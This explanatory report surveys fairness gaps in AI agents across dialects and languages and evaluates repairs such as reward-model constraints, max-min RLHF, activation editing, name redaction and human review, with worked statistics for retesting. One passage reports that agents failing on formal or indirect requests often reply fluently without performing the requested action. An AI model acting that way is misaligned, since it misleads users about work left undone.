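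Many developers test agents on customers simulated by another language model. Seshadri and colleagues found that tests with these customers predicted the agent's success less accurately for speakers of African American Language, with an average error of 20.3 percentage points instead of 11.7. A developer who tested only with simulated customers would probably miss much of the gap in how well the agent serves different users.

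*Lost in the Request* (Chen, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of wording by rewriting requests to email and workplace assistants while keeping the tasks the same. On one set of tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra completed 52.7 percent of conversations in the original wording. Its success rate fell by 14.7 percentage points when software rewrote the requests in Indian English and by 8.7 points in Singapore English, but didn't change in Black South African English.

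These figures are a worst case, because the software applied as many dialect features as it could. The smaller drops are also hard to interpret, since just making the requests more concise lowered success by 9.0 points on the same tasks. Indirect requests, such as "I can't find what time the budget meeting is" instead of "What time is the budget meeting?", lowered success by 22.4 points, more than any dialect did. If some groups of users write this way more often, the agent will serve them worse even if it doesn't react to their dialect, but the study didn't test whether any do.

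When indirect or formal wording caused the agents to fail, they mostly left work undone rather than doing the wrong thing. On another set of tasks, the agent made no tool call in 12.2 percent of cases when requests were worded formally, compared with 0.4 percent with the original wording. Users may not notice an omission, because an agent can reply fluently without having done what they asked, such as sending an email.

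The model with the best overall score was not the most consistent. Chen and colleagues found significant changes in six of eight dialect comparisons for GPT-5.6 Terra and in none for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. But Terra still succeeded on about 38 percent of Indian English requests, close to Kimi's 39.3 percent on the original wording of the same tasks, so a speaker of Indian English would have gained little by switching to Kimi. The dialect gaps in reward models may contribute to these failures, but neither study traced the failures to training.

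### Users who speak different languages

Agents also complete fewer tasks in languages with less text for models to learn from. *BabelArena* (Kuang, Fan et al., 2026) translated 699 tasks, and the tools and databases they required, into 23 languages. All five models tested did worse in languages such as Burmese, Khmer and Tamil than in languages such as English, Chinese and Spanish. Claude Opus 4.8's completion rate fell from 51.3 to 44.8 percent, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 45.9 to 36.4 percent.

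The agents also processed 1.7 to 2.1 times as many input tokens, the units of text by which providers usually charge, in these languages as in English. If a task costs twice as much to attempt and succeeds 45 percent of the time instead of 51, each success costs about 2.3 times as much. Two people who pay for the same token allowance may therefore get very different amounts of work from it.

Some of the gap in success between languages comes from the tests themselves, because a bad translation can make a task impossible. In *OmnilingualGAIA2*, Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues (2026) tried to separate faults in the tests from weaknesses in the agents. They gave seven agents tasks in English and ten other languages, with three attempts at each. The share of tasks that an agent solved at least once was 8.8 to 18.4 percentage points lower in the other languages than in English. For Claude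 Opus 4.7, the researchers attributed 55 percent of the gap to the model, 35 percent to faulty translation and 10 percent to faulty grading.

The gap for Claude was 9.1 points when a task counted as solved if any of three attempts succeeded, but 14.0 points on single attempts. The single-attempt figure is closer to what users experience, because a person who asks an agent to cancel a flight usually gets one attempt. Even if only 55 percent of that figure is real, the real gap is nearly 8 points.

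Caciolai and colleagues conclude that larger models don't close the gap between English and other languages. In one family of Qwen models, English led the average of the other languages by 8.1 points in the smallest version and 12.7 in the largest. But success rates rose in every language, and the gap narrowed slightly in relative terms, as the average for the other languages went from about 55 percent of the English score to about 60 percent.

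An agent's success can also depend on the language of its tools and the content on the user's device. In *SEATauBench* (2026), agents' average success fell from 68 to 55 percent when their tools were described in a mix of English and other languages instead of English alone. This could affect people in countries where software is in several languages. For the phone agents in *Can Agents Work for Everyone?* (2026), success varied by 6.9 percentage points between simulated users who gave identical instructions but had different content on their phones, and by 13.6 points when the task concerned the user's own records. An assessor who tests every language on the same clean phone will miss such differences.

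### Summarising gains across users

When an agent serves many people, a single number can show how unevenly they benefit. The Gini coefficient, which economists use for income, compares every user with every other:

G = sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all i and j ÷ (2 × n² × average gain)

Here xᵢ is one user's gain and n is the number of users. If four users each gain £10, every difference is zero and so is G. If they gain £4, £8, £12 and £16, the differences between the six pairs add up to 40. The formula counts each pair twice, so

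G = 80 ÷ (2 × 16 × 10) = 0.25

The total is £40 in both cases, so a company that reported only the total or the average would not reveal the difference.

The coefficient doesn't show who gains least. Suppose two of the four users write in a dialect. If they gain £4 and £8, their average is £6 and the others' is £14. If they gain £4 and £16, both averages are £10. G is 0.25 in both cases, so the assessor should report group averages too.

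G can also rise when no user is worse off. If all four users gained £4 from an old agent and gain £4, £8, £12 and £16 from a new one, G rises from 0 to 0.25. As with the welfare standards, it helps to look at the lowest gain as well as the spread. The coefficient is unsuitable if some users lose money, because the average gain can then be close to zero and G can exceed 1.

### A new inequality or a cheap advocate

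Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Inequality*, argue that agents could widen social divides through differences in availability, quality and quantity. Some people will have no usable agent, some will have a worse one, and some will be able to run hundreds at once. The paper argues that unequal access to agents differs from unequal access to earlier technology because agents carry out whole tasks and compete directly with one another. A tenant who relies on a weak agent to argue with a landlord may lose the argument because of it, whereas a slow computer would not make the tenant argue any worse.

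The opposing case is that many people have no advocate today. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, point out that the wealthy already have lawyers, brokers and assistants. A cheap agent could compare prices, challenge unfair charges and deal with paperwork for everyone else. Sharp and colleagues accept that widely available agents could do this, for instance by helping people on low incomes claim public services.

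The disagreement depends partly on what users would have done without a weak agent. Suppose a landlord wrongly keeps part of two tenants' deposits, and neither tenant would complain without an agent. A free agent recovers £200 for one, and a premium agent recovers £300 for the other. The gap between the tenants is new, but both are better off. If the landlord then buys a better agent that defeats the free one, the first tenant is back to getting nothing and has also spent time on the dispute.

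Project Deal can't show how people would have done without an agent, because everyone in it had one. People did worse with Haiku than with Opus, but someone who hates haggling might still have done better with Haiku than alone. An experiment to test this would need a third group of people who negotiate for themselves.

People whose agents have to identify themselves as AI might also get worse offers than people who negotiate in person. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026), proposers labelled as human offered 3.17 points to opponents labelled as human and 2.49 to opponents labelled as AI delegates.

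Websites can also refuse access to agents. Pattison and colleagues argue that people should normally be allowed to send an agent to any service they may use themselves, and that a site should restrict agents only to prevent concrete harms. Some platforms' terms already forbid automated access. In a case that Amazon brought against the AI company Perplexity, the court's preliminary ruling suggests that an agent needs the platform's permission as well as the user's. If that view prevails, companies could block agents that help customers find a cheaper rival while promoting their own agents.

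The advocate argument is strongest for tasks without an opponent, such as filling in a benefits form, because one person's success doesn't require another's loss. It is weaker for negotiations, where a better agent on the other side can cancel the benefit.

### Baseline services and matched agents

Sharp and colleagues discuss "universal basic agency", the idea that everyone should be entitled to an agent good enough to be useful, even if others have better ones. A government could run a public agent or subsidise private ones. The researchers warn that relying on one provider could weaken competition and make it hard to switch.

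For claims, forms and searches, a good baseline would help even if premium agents kept improving. In the example with gains of £4, £8, £12 and £16, raising the lowest gain to £8 lowers G from 0.25 to 0.16 and increases the total. The baseline should specify the share of tasks completed in each language, because access to the same model doesn't guarantee the same service. It might also need to give some users a larger token allowance, since someone writing in Tamil may need about twice as many input tokens as an English speaker for the same errand.

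In a negotiation, a baseline limits how badly a user can do but doesn't remove the disadvantage. If companies keep buying stronger agents, a baseline that is adequate one year may be too low the next.

A marketplace could instead match agents of similar capability. The Project Deal estimates suggest that this would remove most of the price gap, since the buyer's and seller's advantages nearly cancel. But two weak agents may still reach a poor agreement. If the model tiers in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* perform similarly in other markets, a pair of basic models would miss 9 percent of the possible joint gain, compared with about 1 percent for a pair of flagship models.

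Matching agents of similar bargaining skill also requires a reliable way to measure that skill, and the success of GPT-4.1-nano shows that model size is a poor substitute. In a small market, matching could prevent a sale if the only person who wants a bicycle has the wrong class of agent. Matching is least practical between a customer and a large company, where the imbalance is likely to be greatest, because the customer can't find an electricity supplier whose agent is equally matched with theirs. The marketplace could lend the customer a stronger agent for the negotiation, provided that agent works for the customer and not for the marketplace.

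## Reducing a gap and checking the repair

A repair has to change the stage that produces the gap. If the payroll agent rejects graduates of foreign colleges because a register omits them, completing the register can help, but a fairer reward model won't. The reverse is true if the cause is that raters marked down employment gaps.

| Where the gap arises | Repair to try first | What can go wrong |
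|---|---|---|
| Too few comparisons from one group | Collect more from that group | Averaging can still erase its view |
| Reward model | Add a fairness constraint, or fit a reward for each group | The policy may not follow the reward |
| The model's reaction to names and similar signals | Remove the signals, or edit the model's internal representations | Other details reveal the group |
| The agent's choice of tools | Require the same checks for everyone | Extra cost and delay |
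| A tool | Replace it | The agent may use the new tool differently |
| The final decision | Add a human reviewer who also sees rejected applicants | The reviewer may copy the agent |

Collecting more data is the least controversial of these. A developer that can afford human judgements for only part of its data may have a model label the rest. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) presents a method that chooses whom to ask by estimating how well the data already represents each kind of person and how much that would improve with more human feedback. The method's guarantee covers that choice but not how the trained model will behave.

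### A fairness constraint on the reward model

Choi and colleagues add a penalty to reward training. Their method, Fairness Aware Reward Optimization (FARO), attaches a group label to each comparison and calculates, for each group i,

qᵢ = average probability the reward model gives to the response that raters preferred

Choi and colleagues call the first version demographic parity. It requires each qᵢ to be within a chosen tolerance of the figure for a reference group. The second, equalized odds, makes this comparison separately for pairs the model ranks correctly and pairs it ranks wrongly. The third, which they call counterfactual fairness though it needs no causal model, compares people who share a characteristic that may legitimately matter, such as age in a teaching tool.

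These names can mislead an employer, because the constraints equalise how well the reward model predicts raters' choices across groups, not the choices themselves. Suppose raters preferred an interview for 60 percent of men and 40 percent of equally qualified women. A reward model that gives the raters' choice a probability of 0.8 for both sexes meets the parity constraint exactly and still reproduces the preference for men. FARO therefore suits a reward model that predicts raters' choices poorly for some groups, but it is the wrong repair when the raters are prejudiced.

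The training minimises

prediction error + λ₁ × violation₁ + λ₂ × violation₂ + …

Each λ starts at zero. The developer fits the reward model, raises λ for every constraint the model breaks, and fits it again. After many rounds, the method averages the models from all of them. It uses probabilities because a count of correct rankings changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient for training. Comparing every group with one reference group reduces the number of comparisons for nine groups from 36 to 8, but two groups that are each within 2 points of the reference group can still be 4 points apart.

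Choi and colleagues prove that the remaining violation shrinks with more rounds of training and more data from the smallest group. The part of the bound that depends on data is about three times as large with 100 comparisons from that group as with 1,000. But the proof relies on convexity, which neural networks lack, so it gives a reason to expect the method to work but no guarantee for a real reward model.

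They also state that a policy trained on the constrained reward will be at least as fair as one trained on the ordinary reward, apart from a small error. This can't always be true. If an opposite gap in the reward had been offsetting a bias in the starting model, removing that gap would bring the bias back. A further bound limits the loss of fairness during training to √(2K), where K is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the usual measure of how far the policy has moved from the starting model. The bound is already 20 percentage points at K = 0.02, and above K = 0.5 it exceeds 100 points and so sets no limit.

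The experiments used three small models and PRISM, a preference dataset that records raters' backgrounds. Some questions in BBQ, a multiple-choice test of stereotyping, don't give enough information to answer them, so the correct choice is "can't be determined". On these questions, every version of FARO lowered every model's bias score. The score fell most for Google's Gemma 2, from 14.73 to 6.81 under the parity constraint, while its accuracy stayed at about 63 percent. On questions that did contain the answer, the bias scores of Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen moved slightly further from zero.

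Choi and colleagues compared FARO with the original language models, so the BBQ results don't separate the effect of the constraints from the effect of any training on PRISM. They used the reward model to score answers or pick the best of ten, but did not train a policy on it. The best evidence that later training passes on a reward model's faults is Song's 2025 thesis, *Group Fairness in Reinforcement Learning and Large Language Models*, which found that a biased reward model could make the small model Phi-1.5 biased during fine-tuning. It is still unclear whether a repaired reward model reliably produces a repaired policy.

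### Separate or more even rewards

If groups of raters want different things, a developer can model their preferences separately instead of averaging them. Gopinadh and colleagues propose Preference-Aware RLHF, which clusters raters by the responses they preferred and fits a reward model to each cluster. In a test with 60 artificial raters, accuracy rose from 46.9 to 67.9 percent, and the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups fell from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points.

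The rise in accuracy is too large to be luck, but it is much less certain that the gap narrowed. The test set held the choices of about 15 raters, or roughly 80 comparisons per group, so the margin of error for a difference between two groups is about 14 points. The order of the groups also changed. The group that the single reward model served best, at 56.2 percent, rose only to 63.5 percent and became the worst served, while another rose from 40.3 to 73.1 percent. Gopinadh and colleagues call the first group the majority, although each of the three groups had 20 raters.

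Like Choi and colleagues, they trained no policy, which leaves out the hardest step. An agent can use separate rewards to write short assessments for recruiters who prefer them and long ones for those who prefer long ones, but those rewards don't determine whether it should count an employment gap against an applicant when the groups disagree about that.

Ouyang and colleagues keep a single reward model and spread its rewards more evenly. They treat rewards as a resource to share out among the comparisons. If aᵢ is the reward difference between the preferred and rejected responses in comparison i, one measure of evenness is

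J = (sum of aᵢ)² ÷ (n × sum of aᵢ²)

The evenness measure, J, is 1 for differences of 2 and 2, and 0.8 for differences of 1 and 3. Training maximises the usual fit to raters' choices plus a small multiple of J. A second version multiplies the two terms instead of adding them.

Reward accuracy was 73.6 and 74.0 percent for the two versions, close to the standard model's 73.8 percent. When Ouyang and colleagues added the same terms to direct preference optimisation of a Llama 3 model, its length-adjusted win rate on a general chat test rose from 16.7 percent to 20.5 and 21.1 percent. These are good results for response quality, but "fairness" here means evenness between kinds of data, such as long and short answers. The only check on social bias compared rewards for more and less stereotypical sentences, and the new methods narrowed the gap. Evenness can also be a mistake, because an assessment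 that invents a qualification should lose by a wider margin than one that contains a clumsy sentence.

### Training for the worst-off group

Max-min training adopts the rule that only the worst-off group counts. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, look for the policy that achieves

the highest possible value of (lowest group's average reward − β × distance from the starting model)

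One method first assigns each rater to whichever of several reward models best predicts her choices, then refits each model to the raters assigned to it, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. At each step of policy training, it finds the group with the lowest expected reward and updates the policy to raise that group's reward.

The downside is easiest to see when two groups want opposite answers. Suppose 70 percent of people want answer A, 30 percent want answer B, and each person's satisfaction is the share of the time they get the answer they want.

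| How often the policy gives A | Majority's satisfaction | Minority's satisfaction | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 1 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 70% of the time | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.58 |
| Half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |

Max-min training selects the bottom row, which raises the worst-off group from 0 to 0.5 but lowers the average from 0.7 to 0.5, because more people lose than gain. If the minority were 1 percent of people, the same rule would lower the average from 0.99 to 0.5. A developer who finds that loss excessive can give the worst-off group extra weight without giving it all the weight.

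Comparing rewards across groups can also misidentify the worst-off group, because the zero point of a reward is arbitrary. Adding 10 to every output of one group's reward model may ensure that the group never counts as worst off. Measuring each group's gain over the starting model's responses solves this, but the gains still aren't on a common scale of welfare.

Chakraborty and colleagues tested the method with raters simulated by GPT-4. As one group's share of the raters fell from half to one in eleven, a single reward model's accuracy for that group dropped from 70.4 to 42 percent. They then trained policies for three pairs of groups and measured how often each policy's answers beat the original model's. For the minority groups in the comparison data, max-min policies won 55.6 to 60 percent of the time, compared with about 45 percent for policies trained on a single reward learned from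 10-to-1 data.

That comparison probably overstates the benefit of max-min training, because the raters used for max-min training appear to have been evenly divided. Its lead for the same groups was 8.0, 2.0 and 2.9 points over a single reward that was also learned from evenly divided raters, and with only 50 test prompts, leads of that size could be due to chance. The other groups did not do worse, so the groups' preferences can't have been directly opposed, as they are in the table. Where one answer can please both groups, the other group may lose little from max-min training.

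The method works less well when the worst-off group is also rare in the data, because that group's reward model learns from few examples. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) trains a shared layer of the reward model on all raters' data and gives each group its own weights on top. In a film-review task where the minority supplied 1 percent of the data, the minority's satisfaction score was 0.687 with the shared layer and 0.590 without it. Knowing the true preferences would have given 0.808.

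On mathematics problems, sharing also helped when the minority made up 10 percent or less, but it did worse at 15 percent (0.277 against 0.317) and 20 percent (0.270 against 0.296). This makes sense if a group with enough data of its own loses something by sharing. The simulated groups were also designed to have part of their preferences in common, which is when sharing should help most. *MPO* (2025) instead balances the groups' preferences in a processing step after training.

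The trade-off in the table disappears if the agent can give each group its own answer, because everyone's satisfaction is 1. Brodkey and colleagues use a similar example to motivate their method. The method keeps a mix of responses for every group and combines them for a user who belongs to several. This avoids training a separate policy for each combination of groups, and ten overlapping groups can produce 1,024 combinations. The agent has to know users' groups in training and in use, and the guarantee is weaker for groups with few raters. The approach suits a personal agent that adapts to its user, but a screening agent makes one decision about each applicant, and adapting that decision to the applicant's sex or race would create a legal problem.

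### Telling the model not to discriminate

The easiest way to reduce a gap in a model's decisions is to add an instruction to the prompt. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested four instructions, from a short reminder about discrimination law to a detailed statement of fair hiring principles. They changed the names on real résumés from IT workers and asked models whether to interview each candidate.

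The instructions worked in a simple setting, where interview rates for Black and white candidates differed by less than 2 percentage points in the four open models. Karvonen and Marks then added details a real employer's prompt might contain, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. The same instructions were no longer enough, and the gap for Mistral Small rose from 2 to 11 points. Across the study, gaps reached 12 points. Every significant bias favoured Black over white candidates or women over men.

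The effects of small prompt changes were hard to predict. With the description of Meta's culture in the prompt, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. Asking the models to reason first removed the gaps, but an instruction to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates brought them back. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language in Meta's description caused the bias, but deleting it left the bias about the same.

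The models are from 2024 and 2025, and more recent audits have often found smaller effects, so an employer shouldn't expect a 12-point gap today. The result still shows that a prompt that passes a test on plain résumés can fail once somebody pastes in a company description. Instructions can also overshoot, as they did when researchers in the large résumé study asked models to favour women. An anti-bias instruction takes almost no effort to add and is worth including, but the employer should test it inside the exact prompt the agent will use.

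### Editing the model's internal representations

Karvonen and Marks had more success with changing how the models process a name. As a language model reads text, each of its layers represents the text as a long list of numbers, called activations. They ran the models on invented cases with signals of different races and averaged the activations for each race. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, u, along which the model's representation of race varies. They found a direction for gender in the same way, then changed every activation v to

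v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v·u is the activation's position along the direction, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions. If those averages are 3 and −1, every activation moves to 1 along that direction and keeps its position in all others. The model then has much less information about race to use, whichever name is on the résumé.

This edit reduced the gaps to under 2.5 points in every realistic setting, and usually to under 1. It also worked when the clue to a candidate's race was a college. Karvonen and Marks removed the names from résumés and added an alumni group from either a historically Black college, such as Howard, or a mostly white one, such as Georgetown. The unedited models favoured candidates from the Black colleges. The edit removed most of that preference, even though Karvonen and Marks had derived the edit from names and explicit statements of race.

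Most models lost little general ability. Scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell by 0.1 to 1.1 points for three models and by 3.7 for the smaller Gemma 3. A cruder edit that set the position to zero left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers. But MMLU doesn't measure how well a model picks good candidates, and the study had no data on which candidates would have done the job well.

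For hiring with an open model, this is the most promising of the repairs to decisions. It requires access to the model's activations, which an employer that rents a closed model doesn't have. Karvonen and Marks studied only two races and two genders, with no tools and no detailed job descriptions. The edit also can't correct disadvantages already in the résumé, such as an employment gap. It could be dangerous in triage, where a patient's sex matters medically.

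### Hiding names

Removing names works when the name is the only clue to a person's group. In the emergency triage audit, removing name, age and sex eliminated nearly all of the differences in Gemini's ratings. Real applications usually contain other clues. In Karvonen and Marks's test, applicants' colleges revealed their race. *Invisible Filters* (2025) describes a hiring model, which Amazon has since abandoned, that penalised phrases such as "women's chess club" because it had learned from data dominated by men.

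Human recruiters can also produce unequal outcomes when candidates' identities are hidden. Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, hides candidates' names, photos, birth dates and gender from the recruiters who search its database. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) still found gender gaps in whom the recruiters selected. Other details may have revealed gender, or the recruiters' criteria may have favoured careers more typical of one gender.

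An employer can check how much a redaction hides by training a classifier to guess applicants' groups from the redacted text. If the classifier is right 80 percent of the time when chance would give 50 percent, the agent can probably pick up the same clues. Deleting more text makes the groups harder to guess but also removes evidence of skill, such as a mention of the women's chess club where an applicant learned to manage a budget.

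### Replacing a tool

The case for replacing a faulty tool is simple, but the benefit depends on what the agent does with the new one. In the earlier example, a classifier that was right 90 percent of the time lifted group B's overall accuracy from 70 to 75 percent, provided the agent still sent it half of the group's cases. If the new tool is slower, the agent might send it only 30 percent of them and rely for the rest on its own judgement, which is right 60 percent of the time. The result is then

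0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 60 = 69 percent

The group ends up slightly worse off even though the tool is better. A rule that sends every applicant's work sample to the classifier would prevent this and bring group B to 90 percent.

If the new classifier scores everyone five points lower, a cutoff of 70 becomes much stricter, and strict cutoffs tend to hurt groups whose skills the tool measures less reliably. The employer should reset the cutoff for everybody before comparing selection rates. Otherwise, it will confuse the effect of the tool with the effect of a stricter cutoff.

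### Adding a human reviewer

The Danish study also provides some of the best evidence on human review, because it covers real recruitment on a large scale. Since 2023, Jobindex has shown recruiters an optional list of recommended candidates for each job. Kaya and Bogers analysed 58,765 jobs for which recruiters contacted about 1.3 million candidates. They compared selection rates for men and women with relevant qualifications, so a ratio of 1 would mean equal treatment of qualified candidates.

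The system's own lists had a ratio of at most 0.699. Recruiters who reviewed those lists reached 0.791, and recruiters who skipped them and searched on their own reached 0.813. Recruiters who reviewed the recommendations and then searched for more people made the fairest selections.

This supports human review, but it doesn't show that review caused the improvement. Recruiters chose when to use the recommendations, often based on the job's industry and how hard it seemed to fill, so the jobs being compared differ. Gender was unknown for 23 percent of the CVs, and Jobindex inferred it for another 36 percent. The recommender matches CVs to job advertisements and is not a language-model agent that generates arguments for its choices.

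Other evidence is much less favourable. *BiasLab* (2026) describes an experiment in which people chose equally between racial groups when they worked alone, but when a biased AI advised them, they picked the candidates it favoured up to 90 percent of the time. One likely reason for the difference is that the Danish recruiters could look for candidates the system had left out. A reviewer who sees only a recommendation and a plausible explanation has little basis for questioning the recommendation.

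A reviewer who checks only the people the agent advances can't help anyone it rejected. Suppose the agent advances 60 of 200 men and 45 of 200 women, and the reviewer removes a tenth of those advanced from each group. The ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is still 0.75. If the reviewer instead looks at rejected applicants near the cutoff and restores 4 men and 10 women who deserve an interview, the totals become 64 and 55 and the ratio rises to 0.86.

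Reviewers also need figures for whole groups, because a single file can't show a skew of a few points. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that human oversight under the EU's act has to protect fundamental rights as well as accuracy, and that it is hard to judge whether a decision is biased when nobody knows the right outcome. It is sensible to have the reviewer judge a random sample of applications before seeing the agent's decisions. Comparing the two sets of judgements shows whether the reviewer is correcting the agent or copying it.

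### When the repair treats people unequally

Some repairs use group membership, which in US hiring can itself be disparate treatment. The clearest cases are repairs that change the decision because of the applicant's group, such as setting a lower cutoff for women, adding points for one race or prompting the agent to favour either group.

Using group data to test or train an agent is different from using it to decide about a person. FARO can produce a reward model with or without the applicant's group as an input. For hiring, leaving the group out is much safer because every applicant faces the same rule, whereas a model that includes it could score identical applications differently by race. Max-min training can sort raters by their preferences without data on their race, and the resulting policy applies to all applicants alike.

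Editing activations is harder to classify. It could count as using race because it locates race in the model's representation of each application, but it moves every application to the same position. This is more like covering applicants' names than adding points for race, so an employer has a good argument that the edit prevents unequal treatment. That argument would be weaker if the employer chose the position to produce a particular share of hires from each race.

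The purpose and timing of a repair also matter, given Ricci v. DeStefano and the Justice Department's June opinion. An employer is in a stronger legal position if it changes the agent for future applicants instead of discarding past results, and if it can show that the repair corrects an error, such as a classifier that misreads foreign certificates. Refusing such a repair is also risky, because a plaintiff could propose it as a less discriminatory alternative.

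A matched-pair audit is a useful check on the repaired agent. If the man's version won 40 of 60 split decisions before the repair and the woman's version wins 42 of 60 afterwards, the employer has replaced women's claim of disparate treatment with men's.

### Testing the repaired agent

The retest needs new cases and new names, because a developer who adjusted the agent until it passed the old ones may have fixed only those. Both the old and repaired versions should judge the new cases. Otherwise, the gap might look smaller only because the new cases are easier. The prompts should include the employer's real job description and company information, given how much such details changed Karvonen and Marks's results.

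Before testing, the assessor should write down the largest gap the employer would accept. A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that the gap is gone. Suppose the original agent favours men in 40 of 1,000 pairs and women in 20, a gap of 2 points. The repaired agent favours men in 30 and women in 26, a gap of 0.4 points. The improvement of 1.6 points is only about 1.5 standard errors. With 4,000 pairs and the same rates, the improvement would be about 3 standard errors, which is convincing evidence that the repair helped. Even then, the remaining gap could be anywhere from about −0.3 to 1.1 points, so the test couldn't rule out a gap of one point.

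The assessor should calculate the noise floor in the same way for both versions, with the same number of groups and repeated runs. A repair can seem to work just by making the agent more erratic. If the noise floor rises from 4 to 5 points and names matter as much as before, the spread between groups might rise from 6 to about 6.7, and the ratio of spread to noise would fall from 1.5 to 1.34. The assessor can avoid mistaking this lower ratio for progress by comparing the groups' average scores directly.

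The retest should cover every group, including those the repair wasn't meant to affect. In Gopinadh and colleagues' study, the best-served group became the worst served, and a repair that helps women on average could still harm women over fifty. The assessor should also report each group's rate before and after the repair, because a gap can close when results get worse for the better-served group.

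Assessors have to measure accuracy on the task itself, since a general knowledge test won't show whether the agent still recognises a good payroll clerk. They can compare the agent's judgements with work sample scores given by people who don't know the applicant's group. Later job performance is better evidence but takes months to collect.

The assessor then tests each stage after the repair. If the reward model was changed, those stages are the trained policy, the agent with its tools, and the final decisions after human review. The gap can return at any of them, for instance if later training on checkable problems shifts the model again or if recruiters override the agent more often for one group. After that, the assessor monitors real selection rates and tests again when there is a new base model, tool or company description.

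If the repair fails, the next attempt will draw on the cases it failed on, so the next retest needs new ones. The employer should report every attempt, because an agent that hasn't improved can still pass by chance. Suppose a test has an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap that is still there. An agent that never improves has a 20 percent chance of passing each test, but a 67 percent chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of passing at least once in five attempts.
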